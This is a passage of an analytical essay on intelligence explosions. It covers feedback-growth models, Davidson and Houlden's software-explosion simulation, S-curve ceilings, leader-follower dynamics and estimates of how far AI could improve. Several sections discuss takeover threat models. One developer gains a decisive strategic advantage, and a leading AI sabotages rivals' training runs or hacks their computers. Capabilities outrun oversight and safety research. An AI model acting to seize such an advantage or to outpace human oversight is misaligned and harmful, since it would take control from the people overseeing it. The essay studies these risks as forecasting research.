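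The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the research that doubles computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades to develop, and better methods for training a model from scratch take months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that is a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and those gains would probably soon run out. Eth and Davidson (2025) suggest in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI systems might shorten the training of their successors, but Ord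 expects training time to reach a minimum too.

With such a minimum, growth is slower than hyperbolic but can still be fast. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five take just under four years. After that, speed doubles every month, which multiplies it by 4,096 each year.

Ord combines the minimum generation time with a ceiling on capability and gets a rise with four phases:

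- People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- AI does more and more of the work, generation time falls towards machine speed, and growth becomes faster than exponential.
- AI does all the work, generation time can fall no further, and growth is exponential again at a much faster rate.
- Capability passes an inflection point and levels off at the ceiling.

He finds this sequence plausible if each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. The whole path is an S-curve, but a logistic curve fitted to the period of human research would miss the acceleration.

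### Why measurements now cannot settle the matter

If m determines whether growth speeds up, measuring it seems natural. The exponent m is the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%, and a laboratory could estimate it from its own recent progress.

Ord argues that no such estimate can confirm or rule out an explosion. Outside the simple feedback equation, m can change as capability rises. The date at which capability would become infinite depends on the total time spent at every level from here to infinity. If growth is slow now but speeds up later, the slow stretch may delay that date without preventing it. Growth that is fast now may also slow later.

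The same difficulty applies to less extreme outcomes. The time from today's AI to systems far above human level is the sum of the times spent at the levels in between, and nobody can take measurements at those levels yet. An m of 1.2 today is some evidence for an explosion, just as 0.8 would be some evidence against one, but either value could change as AI improves.

Acceleration on its own is also weak evidence that intelligence will reach infinity in a finite time. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a modeller using the simple equation would infer that m was above 1 and that the measure was heading for infinity. Ord notes that the same figures fit a curve of the form e^(0.05t²), which speeds up forever but is finite on every date.

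Measurement error adds to the problem. If capability rises tenfold, the speed of improvement rises 8.9-fold when m is 0.95 and 11.2-fold when m is 1.05. Only the second process reaches infinity in finite time, but METR's time horizons are far too imprecise to distinguish 8.9 from 11.2 and so show which process is under way.

Ord also recommends watching how m changes, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that regulators might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

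### Davidson and Houlden's model

A quantitative model has to assume how the returns to research will change on the way to the ceiling. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) makes this assumption explicit in a simulation for the research organisation Forethought. The simulation begins when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's computing power stays fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from better software, which here includes algorithms, training data and techniques for getting more out of a trained model.

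Davidson and Houlden measure software in equivalent workers, so software has doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same computers. They assume software has recently doubled every three months. Their results depend on three quantities.

The initial speed-up is the factor by which full automation accelerates software progress at first. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Five researchers they cite gave estimates equivalent to a speed-up of about 10 when asked directly, and about 28 when asked about each source separately. A simple economic calculation gives 15. Having 30 times as many workers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate work and share the same computers. Having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. The median of 8 is lower than all three figures partly because weaker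 AI systems will already have made some of the easiest improvements.

Returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The estimated range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The median is based on computer vision data, with several rough adjustments.

The distance to the ceiling is how much software can still improve. The estimated range is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, based partly on a comparison with human learning and partly on guesswork.

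The relation between r and m follows from the growth equation. In this model, research uses both labour and computing power, and a number α gives the weight of labour. Because computing power is fixed, the exponent on the software level is 1 + λα − β. Davidson and Houlden write p for λα and define r as p/β. Substituting p/r for β gives

m = 1 + p(1 − 1/r)

So m is above 1 exactly when r is, but the two can have quite different values. The median values of α and λ are 0.5 and 0.6, which makes p equal to 0.3. With that p, an r of 1.2 gives an m of only 1.05, and the full range of r, from 0.4 to 3.6, gives values of m from 0.55 to 1.22.

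The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Double the level of software.
2. Move the clock forward by the current doubling time.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), which shortens it if r is above 1 and lengthens it if r is below 1.
4. Subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r is zero when software reaches the ceiling.

The model imposes its ceiling by subtracting from r. As r approaches zero, 1/r grows without limit, m falls without limit and the doubling time becomes infinite. A constant m could not produce a ceiling, because growth would continue forever even if m were negative.

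Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn from their ranges and counted how often it packed several years of progress into a short period:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total AI progress at the recent pace. About three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. In the model, growth in computing power accounts for half of recent progress. Computing power then stays fixed, so software has to make six years' worth of its own progress to equal three years of total progress. At four doublings a year, that is 24 doublings. By the same calculation, ten years of total progress takes 80.

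### A worked run

The median speed-up of 8 cuts the doubling time from three months to 0.375 months, or about eleven days. This example starts with r at 1.2, p at 0.3 and a ceiling 20 doublings away, which is a millionfold improvement (6 orders of magnitude) and the lower end of the range. The first doubling takes 0.375 months, and the multiplier in step 3 is 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so the second takes 0.362 months. Each doubling lowers r by 0.06, to 0.96 after four. The fifth doubling is the fastest, at 0.346 months, and each later one takes longer than the one before.

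In the model, the first ten doublings take 3.7 months, and 17 happen in the first year. The eighteenth takes nearly five months, the nineteenth more than a year and the twentieth almost five years. Most of the doublings on the way to the ceiling happen before the levelling off becomes obvious.

With a ceiling 53 doublings away, or 16 orders of magnitude, the first ten doublings take 3.4 months and the first year brings 28. With a ceiling ten orders of magnitude lower, the first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about ten days longer. The difference is much larger over a full year. The lower ceiling allows 17 doublings, which is a factor of 131,000, or about two years of total progress. The higher ceiling's 28 doublings are a factor of 268 million, or three and a half years of progress.

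The feedback loop adds little to these totals. If r starts at 1.2, it stays above 1 for only about the first sixth of the doublings to the ceiling. The fastest doubling is 8% shorter than the first in one run and 16% shorter in the other. If AI had made research eight times as fast and kept it there, software would have doubled 32 times in the year, more than in either run. Ord makes a similar point about risk, arguing that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of human-paced progress.

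Other values of r change the picture:

| r at the start | m at the start | Doublings in first year, ceiling 20 away | Doublings in first year, ceiling 53 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 7 | 7 |
| 1.2 | 1.05 | 17 | 28 |
| 3.6 | 1.22 | all 20, in 3.1 months | all 53, in 3.5 months |

With low returns, progress fades so early that the height of the ceiling makes no difference in the first year. If returns are high, software reaches the ceiling within months wherever it is, and its height is almost the only thing that matters. Davidson and Houlden therefore say that ten years of progress in one year requires both a distant ceiling and returns that stay favourable until software is close to it.

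The conversion from orders of magnitude to doublings is uncertain. The ceiling is estimated in terms of training efficiency, but Davidson and Houlden think that software measured in equivalent workers, the model's unit, doubles about twice as often. The upper end of the range could therefore be about 106 doublings away in that unit, rather than 53. With r at 1.2, the higher ceiling raises the first year's total from 28 doublings to 38. It also helps explain how some of their simulations reach the 80 doublings needed for ten years of progress.

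### What the model leaves out

No data support the assumption that r falls steadily, yet it greatly affects how fast software improves, even for a given ceiling and starting r. If r stayed at 1.2 until software hit the ceiling, software would make all 53 doublings in 9.3 months, rather than 28 doublings in a year. Davidson and Houlden say that the assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse while software is still far below the ceiling, perhaps because further progress needs huge experiments, or they might hold up until software is within an order of magnitude of it.

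The model also has no minimum generation time. In the run with r at 3.6 and the ceiling 53 doublings away, the fastest doubling takes less than five hours. Some software changes can be made that quickly, but a company could not train a new frontier model from scratch in that time with anything like today's methods. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which part of each improvement goes into shortening training. It gave a 57% chance of three years of progress in one year and a 19% chance of ten, almost the same as before. But in that version training can become as short as progress requires, and a fixed minimum, as Ord expects, would slow the fastest runs.

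Other omissions make the model's estimates of progress too low. Computing power would probably keep growing after AI took over the research. AI would also speed up progress before it could do all of the work, and a version of the model with this gradual build-up raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%. But that version also starts with higher returns and a more distant ceiling, so the build-up may not be the cause of the increase.

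The simulation leaves out factors that could make its estimates too high or too low. It follows smooth trends, so it can't represent a radically better approach to AI, or a stall soon after automation. It assumes that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. It also assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce computing power to a fixed degree, and a tighter shortage would reduce the gains. Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures.

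The ceiling is the part of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that its authors are least sure of. In the discussion under the LessWrong version, one of them accepted that the true uncertainty about the ceiling's height is much wider than the range used in the simulations. A wider range would put more probability on very large explosions.

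## When a rise that levels off still counts as an explosion

In one run of Davidson and Houlden's model, software efficiency levels off after twenty doublings, at about a million times its starting level. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can therefore accept that progress follows an S-curve and still argue that a rise this large counts as an explosion.

### The reply in premises

The reply has three premises:

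1. The consequences of a rise in AI capability depend on how far AI gets beyond human level and how quickly it gets there, not on whether growth could continue forever.
2. The ceiling on AI capability lies above the level at which those consequences set in.
3. Self-improvement carries AI past that level before the process runs short of anything it needs.

Therefore a rise that levels off has the same consequences as one that never does.

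Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2, because the ceiling could be very high and the loop could still stall halfway up.

Chalmers (2010) gives an early version of the reply in *The Singularity*. He grants that the laws of physics rule out endless growth in speed or intelligence. But he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so both might still be "pushed far beyond human capacity in a relatively short time". He uses "singularity" to mean Good's feedback loop, whether or not anything in it goes to infinity.

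His formal argument needs only a limited number of generations. Suppose each AI system is better than its creator by a factor δ at some ability, and that a hundredfold improvement would put AI far above human level. Reaching that level then takes ln 100 / ln δ generations. If each system is 10% better than the last, 49 generations are enough, and if each is twice as good, seven are. Improvement could then stop for good without affecting the conclusion.

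Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) responds to an argument by Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library, that self-improving systems tend in practice to show linear or S-shaped progress. Yudkowsky agreed that even the smartest mind would eventually run out of atoms and usable energy, but he wrote that inferring there is nothing to worry about commits the fallacy of "bounded, therefore harmless". He gave the example that "A supernova isn't infinitely hot, but it's pretty darned hot", and said a flame-resistant suit won't save anyone standing next to it.

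The comparison with a supernova shows that something can have a limit and still be dangerous. It doesn't show that AI would be dangerous, because a candle flame has a limit too. We also know how hot supernovae get, while people disagree about how high AI's limit is.

### How far and how fast

Chalmers defines AI+ as AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as AI at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++, though he thinks years would not be an unreasonable guess.

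In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel count a rise to 100 or 1,000 times human-level general intelligence as an explosion. At 1,000 times the human level, AI would make discoveries and inventions a thousand times as fast as people do now. They picture an AI scientist going from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. That is slightly generous, since Einstein took about nine years from leaving school to publishing special relativity, and a thousandth of that is just over three days.

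Neither definition requires growth to continue beyond the stated level. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that even a climb to 1,000H that took a century would be "an explosion of sorts", because it would leave the world very different for the rest of history.

The two definitions treat speed of thought differently. Chalmers stipulates that running faster does not make a system more intelligent. Loosemore and Goertzel count both speed and depth of thought, so a mind that matched the best human physicist's but ran a thousand times as fast would be at 1,000H. Under Chalmers's definition, that mind would not even be AI+. Anyone who uses the reply therefore has to say whether the consequences depend on speed, depth of thought, or both.

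It also matters which abilities improve. Chalmers separates the ability that feeds the loop, such as programming, from the abilities that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. An explosion in the first produces an explosion in the second only if the two are closely enough connected. He expects that they will be, but considers the strength of the connection an open question. Ord gives a reason for doubt in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance on other problems might plateau. He argues that even an AI system with unlimited computing power might not surpass people at everything.

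Some evidence against premise 1 comes from AI that is already superhuman at some tasks. In a July 2026 Noahpinion post, *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, the economics writer Noah Smith described an AI model that had disproved an 87-year-old mathematical conjecture, and then observed that "the world remains much the same". Most people's working lives had hardly changed, and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. Smith reports one explanation that governance and other frictions slow the effects, and another that intelligence itself brings diminishing returns.

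If the first explanation is right, the consequences depend on how quickly people use AI as well as how capable it is. If the second is right, the level of capability at which AI transforms society is higher than most people assumed, or may not exist. But the evidence covers only a short period, and the AI was superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others. The evidence counts against the idea that outstanding mathematical ability transforms a society at once, but it is much weaker evidence about AI that is far better than people at nearly everything.

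### Whether the loop gets far enough

Chalmers supports premise 2 by arguing that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the upper limit of intelligence. This is a reason to expect some room above the best humans, but it doesn't show that there is enough room for AI++.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious threat to the loop itself. In his illustration, one generation improves on its predecessor by 10%, the next by 5% and the next by 2.5%. If the gains keep halving and compound, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. That would be AI+ if the process started from the best human, but the gain would be far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a person. Chalmers expects better returns than this, partly because of the Turing comparison that Thorstad criticises.

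He also notes that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of a resource such as energy. He expects the foreseeable supply to last for many generations of AI+, and thinks the AI systems will find more. In his view, a deliberate choice is more likely to end the process: people might prevent further development, or the AI systems might see no benefit in building successors. The rise could then level off far below any technical limit.

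### Four cases

To separate the effects of height and speed, suppose AI starts at 1H and grows exponentially until it hits a ceiling. The ceiling is either 1,000H or 2H, and AI reaches it in either one year or fifty.

| Ceiling | Time to reach it | Doubling time | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000H | 1 year | 5 weeks | 5.6 times the capability |
| 1,000H | 50 years | 5 years | 3.5% |
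| 2H | 1 year | 1 year | 19% |
| 2H | 50 years | 50 years | 0.35% |

The reply is strongest for a rise to 1,000H in a year, which is an intelligence explosion by any of these definitions. Nobody could tell it from a rise without a ceiling until the last few weeks of that year, when AI would already be several hundred times human level.

If the same rise takes fifty years, AI is only at 4H after ten years and 16H after twenty. Governments and companies could watch each stage and respond before the next. The world at the end would still be transformed, because Karnofsky's standard sets no time limit and the industrial revolution itself took generations. Loosemore and Goertzel would call this rise an explosion even though it is slow, but that is mostly a choice of words.

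With a ceiling of 2H, a one-year rise would be a shock because employers and armies would gain access to systems twice as capable as the best people. After that the systems would stop improving, and everyone could adapt to a fixed level of AI. The reply fails for any consequence that requires AI++, though Chalmers suggests that AI with a small gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed might have some of the effects of an explosion.

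A rise from 1H to 2H over fifty years is growth of 1.4% a year, slower than many economies grow. The S-curve objection is right in this case, because growth this slow is not an explosion. AI might still have transformed society when it reached 1H, especially if people could run many copies, but the growth that followed would have added little.

### What depends on height and what on speed

How high the rise goes determines which problems AI can solve and whether people can follow the solutions. In an example from MIRI's reply to Chollet, someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner could not have told that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. People might be equally unable to tell what plans made by a 1,000H system would do. A slower rise would give them time to study and to build tools for checking such plans,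 but it would not by itself close the gap in understanding.

The extremes on Chalmers's list of possible outcomes, cures for all known diseases and the end of the human race, also depend mainly on height. AI that can design such cures can do so whether it took one year to develop or fifty. But predictions that depend on the AI at the end of an explosion being omniscient or perfectly rational, an assumption Ord criticises, do not apply to a plateau at 1,000H.

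The speed of the rise determines how much time people have to respond. Loosemore and Goertzel compare a first human-level system that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months. At those rates, AI would reach 1,000H in fifty years or in twenty months. They discuss this contrast under the heading of public perception and regard the underlying processes as fairly similar. That understates the difference, because a government with fifty years can pass laws, see how they work and amend them, which it could hardly do in twenty months.

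Acceleration isn't necessary for speed to be dangerous. Ord expects several of the dangers of an explosion to appear even with his plain tenfold speed-up:

- Capabilities may outrun safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to understand what is happening.
- Each new model may be such a large step that nobody gets to learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate power.
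- A rival a few months behind may be much further behind in capability, which makes it more likely that one developer takes everything.

If a company releases a new model every four months, a tenfold speed-up would put more than three years of ordinary progress into each release. But the dangers require AI to have some room to improve. If the ceiling were only two years of ordinary progress away, AI would reach it in about ten weeks at that speed, and the surprises would then end.

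Some consequences require a rise that is both high and fast. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to let one project dominate the world. To gain one, a project must become capable enough to overcome everyone else well before its rivals do. A fifty-year climb to 1,000H provides the capability, but a project with a three-month lead would be only 3.5% more capable than its rivals. The same lead would give a larger advantage in a one-year climb to 2H, but probably not enough to defeat the rest of the world.

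### How a ceiling lets followers catch up

The reply's conclusion is too strong when applied to the distribution of power. Even a very high ceiling on growth can lead to a different distribution than unbounded growth would.

If two developers' AIs both grow more capable by a factor of e (about 2.7) every month, and one developer is three months ahead, its AI is e³, or about 20, times as capable as the other's. That ratio would stay the same for as long as both kept growing at that rate. In a hyperbolic rise, the ratio would increase. For example, if capability x grew at a rate of kxᵐ, with m at 2 and k at 0.1 a year, a leader that started from 1 would reach infinity when a follower three months behind was at 40.

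If both developers instead follow logistic curves towards the same ceiling, the lead disappears:

| Leader's share of the ceiling | Follower's share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 20 |
| 50% | 4.7% | 10.5 |
| 90% | 31% | 2.9 |
| 99% | 83% | 1.2 |

The leader takes 4.6 months to go from 50% to 99%. In that time its advantage falls from more than tenfold to about 20%.

The absolute gap between the leader and the follower is widest about six weeks after the leader passes the halfway point, when the leader is at 82% of the ceiling and the follower at 18%. By then, the ratio between them has already begun to shrink. If what matters is how many more workers or weapons designs one side has than the other, the leader may be strongest at that point.

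A higher ceiling makes the lead last longer, but not by much. If the leader starts at 1 and the ceiling is 100, it stays at least ten times as capable as the follower for 4.7 months and at least twice as capable for 7.5 months. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold, to 10,000, extends those periods to 9.3 and 12.1 months, an increase of less than five months each. The growth rate matters far more. If AI grew by a factor of e each year instead of each month, a three-month lead would never make the leader more than 28% more capable than the follower.

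The developers might not all have the same ceiling. A leader with more chips could level off higher. Ord counts flaws in the starting AI among the possible ceilings, and asks whether all intelligence explosions must end at the same level. If they don't, the follower might stay behind permanently, or it might overtake a leader that started from a worse design. Stealing or copying the leader's methods would shorten the lag.

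A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to stop the follower. Chalmers makes a related point about individual systems, which is that the first AI+ might be free to build greater successors, but existing AI+ could block a later one from doing so. In the example with the higher ceiling, a leader with a tenfold advantage would have about nine months to act. That is long enough to break into a rival's computers or sabotage its training runs, if AI can do this reliably. It is probably too short for a plan that depends on new factories, unless AI also speeds up construction greatly.

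The leader must also be willing to act, and certain enough of its advantage to take the risk. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to prevent the Soviet Union from developing its own. An AI developer would have less time to decide, would probably be subject to a government, and might not know how far behind its rivals were. But stopping a rival with software might kill far fewer people than a nuclear war, which could make it more tempting.

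Experts have long disagreed about this. Loosemore and Goertzel quote the futurist Anders Sandberg, who reported after a workshop that some participants expected self-improvement to be so fast compared with society's ability to adapt that the winner would take all. Others thought it would be slow enough for several superintelligent agents to emerge. The example suggests they disagreed more about growth rates and lags than about how high the ceiling was.

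### Whether steady progress makes the question unimportant

Noah Smith accepts that an intelligence explosion would be a very big deal but doubts that people should spend so much time arguing about whether one will happen. In a November 2026 post on Noahpinion, he points out that AI went from struggling with simple arithmetic to solving problems beyond any human mathematician in about three years, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. He expects that if AI keeps improving at its current steady rate, it will become superhuman in most domains within fairly few years, so people alive today would see AI that looked like a god with or without a self-improvement loop.

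He adds that little can be done about an explosion. Halving the rate of progress would only delay its start, for example from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could enforce one. Once the explosion began, AI safety research would fall behind immediately.

Smith's first point weakens the S-curve objection. If steady progress can carry AI far beyond human ability, disproving the explosion does not show that AI will stop before it transforms society. A critic would also have to show that ordinary progress will level off before then.

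But it also matters when that level is reached. The economist Robin Hanson objected to Chalmers that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to AI++ levels of intelligence even without an explosion. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity*, his reply to critics, that Hanson "ignores the crucial temporal element". IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years, well short of AI++. Smith's position is stronger than Hanson's because the steady progress Smith describes would take years, not centuries. That shorter delay could still determine what people are able to do.

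Suppose steady progress would bring AI to some dangerous level in ten years, and AI researchers working ten times as fast would bring it there in one. A safety method that takes two years to develop and test would be ready eight years early in the first case and a year late in the second. AI could help with the safety research too, but only if people could trust its results. Even then, some tests take a fixed amount of time.

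Smith himself says that slowing AI down so that safety research can catch up might work if progress is steady, but not if it is explosive. So by his own account, the best policy depends on which kind of progress we get, and that is a reason to keep asking.

He also treats a slowdown mainly as a way to delay the start of an explosion, whereas its supporters want to control how fast the explosion proceeds. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants to pace advances in capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommend that the United States prepare now in case it has to slow automated AI research. They want measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown.

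If such measures cut a tenfold speed-up to a threefold one, a decade of progress would take three years and four months instead of one year. The two-year safety method in the example would then be ready sixteen months early. Smith doubts that slowing an explosion could make it safe, and competition between companies and countries might prevent a slowdown. But he thinks a slowdown is possible if people become frightened enough, and one during the rise would give them more time when it was scarcest.

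## How far above human level the ceiling could lie

The argument that a bounded rise in intelligence would have the same consequences as an endless one requires a ceiling well above human level. Chalmers argued that we should expect such a ceiling because evolution is unlikely to have stopped near the maximum. Researchers at Forethought have since tried to estimate how many orders of magnitude of improvement remain. However, their figures measure computing resources, which are hard to convert into a level of intelligence.

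### Why "twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning

One person can be twice as heavy as another because weight, unlike intelligence, has a zero and a unit. IQ tests only rank people. The test makers set the average at 100 and assign the other scores by how rare they are, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord identifies two problems. The first is that researchers disagree about what intelligence is. Most AI tests measure what share of a set of tasks a system can do. François Chollet thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, so ability has to be compared with the data and computing power that went into it. On his view, a program that learned chess from a hundred games would be more intelligent than an equally strong one that needed a hundred million.

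The second problem would remain even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems. A ranking shows which of two systems is more intelligent, but not by how much. Three ranked systems could score 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 10 and 100. The best would be three times as intelligent as the worst on the first scale and a hundred times as intelligent on the second.

Loosemore and Goertzel's "1,000H" has the same weakness. It is clear what it means for a mind to run a thousand times as fast as a person's, or for one mind to have a thousand copies, but nobody has said what it would mean to think a thousand times as deeply.

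### What chess ratings show

The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion in a post for CITP. Like Thorstad, he pointed out that the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. Felten found it plausible that designing machines is similar, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bring only linear gains in its skill as a designer. Intelligence I would then follow an equation such as

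dI/dt = k log I

and grow only slightly faster than a straight line.

Ord replies that the line is straight because of the unit. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in a program's rating is also an exponential rise in its odds of winning. Game results don't determine which of the two is the program's real ability.

Felten could reply that his point survives a change of units, because he is comparing what goes into a chess program with what comes out. But his equation also assumes that a machine's design skill determines how many points of intelligence it adds each year. It might instead determine the percentage by which intelligence grows:

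dI/dt = kI log I

Ord studies this equation too. Under it, the logarithm of I grows exponentially, so I itself grows much faster than exponentially. Suppose intelligence starts at 10 under both equations and initially grows at 23% a year. After 20 years, it is about 82 under Felten's equation and about 24 million under the one Ord studies. In both cases design skill is the logarithm of intelligence, as in the analogy with chess, so we can't use the analogy to decide which to expect.

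### Tests that stop at 100%

Most AI tests report the percentage of problems a system solves, which cannot exceed 100%. One example is FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set between them and reduced it from 50 problems to 43.

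The best scores on such a test follow an S-curve. They stay flat while the problems are too hard for any system, rise steeply while systems are learning to solve them, and level off once systems can solve nearly all of them. Because the test has a maximum score, they would level off even if systems kept improving. A successor slightly better at mathematics than Astra would score close to 100%, and so would one that could settle questions mathematicians have failed to answer for a century.

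Converting the scores to odds helps only up to a point. A system that solves 5% of the problems has odds of 1 to 19 on each, and one that solves 97.6% has odds of about 41 to 1. That nearly 800-fold improvement would equal a gain of about 1,150 rating points in chess, though this is only an illustration because it treats the problems as equally hard. When a system solves every problem, the odds become infinite, and the test can no longer distinguish it from a better system.

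Test makers can write harder problems, as Epoch did when it added Tier 4, but that gets difficult once people can't solve the problems or check the answers themselves. Chess programs can be rated by playing each other, so their ratings kept rising after they passed the best humans. Most intellectual work has no similar head-to-head contest. An AI's scores may therefore flatten because people have run out of ways to measure its ability, even if that ability is still growing.

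### Why the lowest ceiling comes first

AI could level off for several unrelated reasons. Ord's list runs roughly from the highest ceiling to the lowest:

| Source of the ceiling | Why it limits AI |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, could lose a game in which it started at a disadvantage, and could not predict some chaotic systems. |
| Available resources | The solar system has one star out of 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow. |
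| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows. |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far below what the same computing power could support. |
| Training data | The data contain little about skills that people can't put into words, or about the context of particular situations. |
| The AI that starts the process | Its own limitations may stop the rise before any of the other ceilings matter. |

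As AI improves, it reaches the lowest of these ceilings first, and the higher ones make no difference until someone finds a way past it. If neural networks can't get far beyond the best humans, for example, it doesn't matter that physics would allow much more.

However, some of these ceilings can move. Engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, and AI researchers might likewise replace silicon chips or neural networks with something better. The switch could take years, so AI might level off for a while and then start improving again. The limits of physics are fixed, so an estimate based on them gives the highest possible ceiling, but AI could first level off at a much lower level.

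### How much software could improve

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much further effective compute could grow. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so a developer that gets the same results from a tenth of the chips has raised its effective compute tenfold. Because the factors multiply, their orders of magnitude can be added. The researchers set aside regulation and other human constraints, and they accept that progress could slow long before it reaches the physical limits.

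They estimate the room for better software by comparing AI with the human brain:

1. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations. A brain would reach that total by performing 10^15 operations a second for about thirty years.
2. Training a model called GPT-6 would take about 10^29 operations, if the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 were as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They made this projection in February 2025, before OpenAI had released any model with that name.
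3. If an operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, the model's training is 10^5 times less efficient than human learning. Software could then improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.
4. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's would add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude.
5. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

The first 5 orders of magnitude have the best support, because human brains already learn with about that little computation, though nobody knows precisely how much a brain does. A baby's brain is also the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolutionary search, which the estimate does not count. An AI company might have to do a similar search before its models could learn as efficiently as a child.

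In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden made a more detailed estimate, which they used in their simulation. They assumed that the first AI able to take over AI research would need 10^28 operations of training. That is 4 orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime of learning, and they widened the gap to a range of 2 to 6. They then listed ways in which learning could become more efficient than it is in people:

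| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Data of higher quality | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3 to 10 times |
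| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination than human language allows | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the lowest figures gives about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the highest gives 90 trillion, or roughly 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure from 14 to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude.

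The largest potential gain comes from training a network smaller than the brain on more data than a person gets. A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, counting one per second. Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb among AI developers, recommends training a network on about 20 pieces of data per adjustable connection. By that rule, a brain would need two million times as much data as it gets, and a smaller network trained on more data could match it with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. Evolution could not have used this method, since no animal lives long enough to absorb so much data. But brains may not follow the same rule as artificial networks, which is why the range for this gain is so wide.

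Some of the other gains come from methods that computers can use but brains can't. A brain adjusts each connection using only nearby signals, whereas a training program can adjust every connection in a network based on the final result. Engineers can also reuse the same set of connections in many parts of a network. The brain has an advantage too, because its hardware and its way of learning evolved together, while AI software would have to run on existing chips.

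These estimates concern how much more capable AI could become with a fixed amount of training. They don't imply that an expert-level AI could shrink by the same factor, and no software will ever give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top scientist. The gains would also be far larger than any on record. Davidson and Houlden cite Epoch's finding that training a model to the level of GPT-2 became 100 times as efficient in three years, the largest gain they know of. Since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, they treat 6 to 16 orders of magnitude as 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

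### How much chips could improve and multiply

Davidson and colleagues measure chips by the operations they perform per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13. Epoch estimates that the existing type of chip could become about 200 times as efficient. Going further would require a different technology.

For the ultimate limit, they use a result from physics called Landauer's limit. Erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

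E = k_B T ln 2

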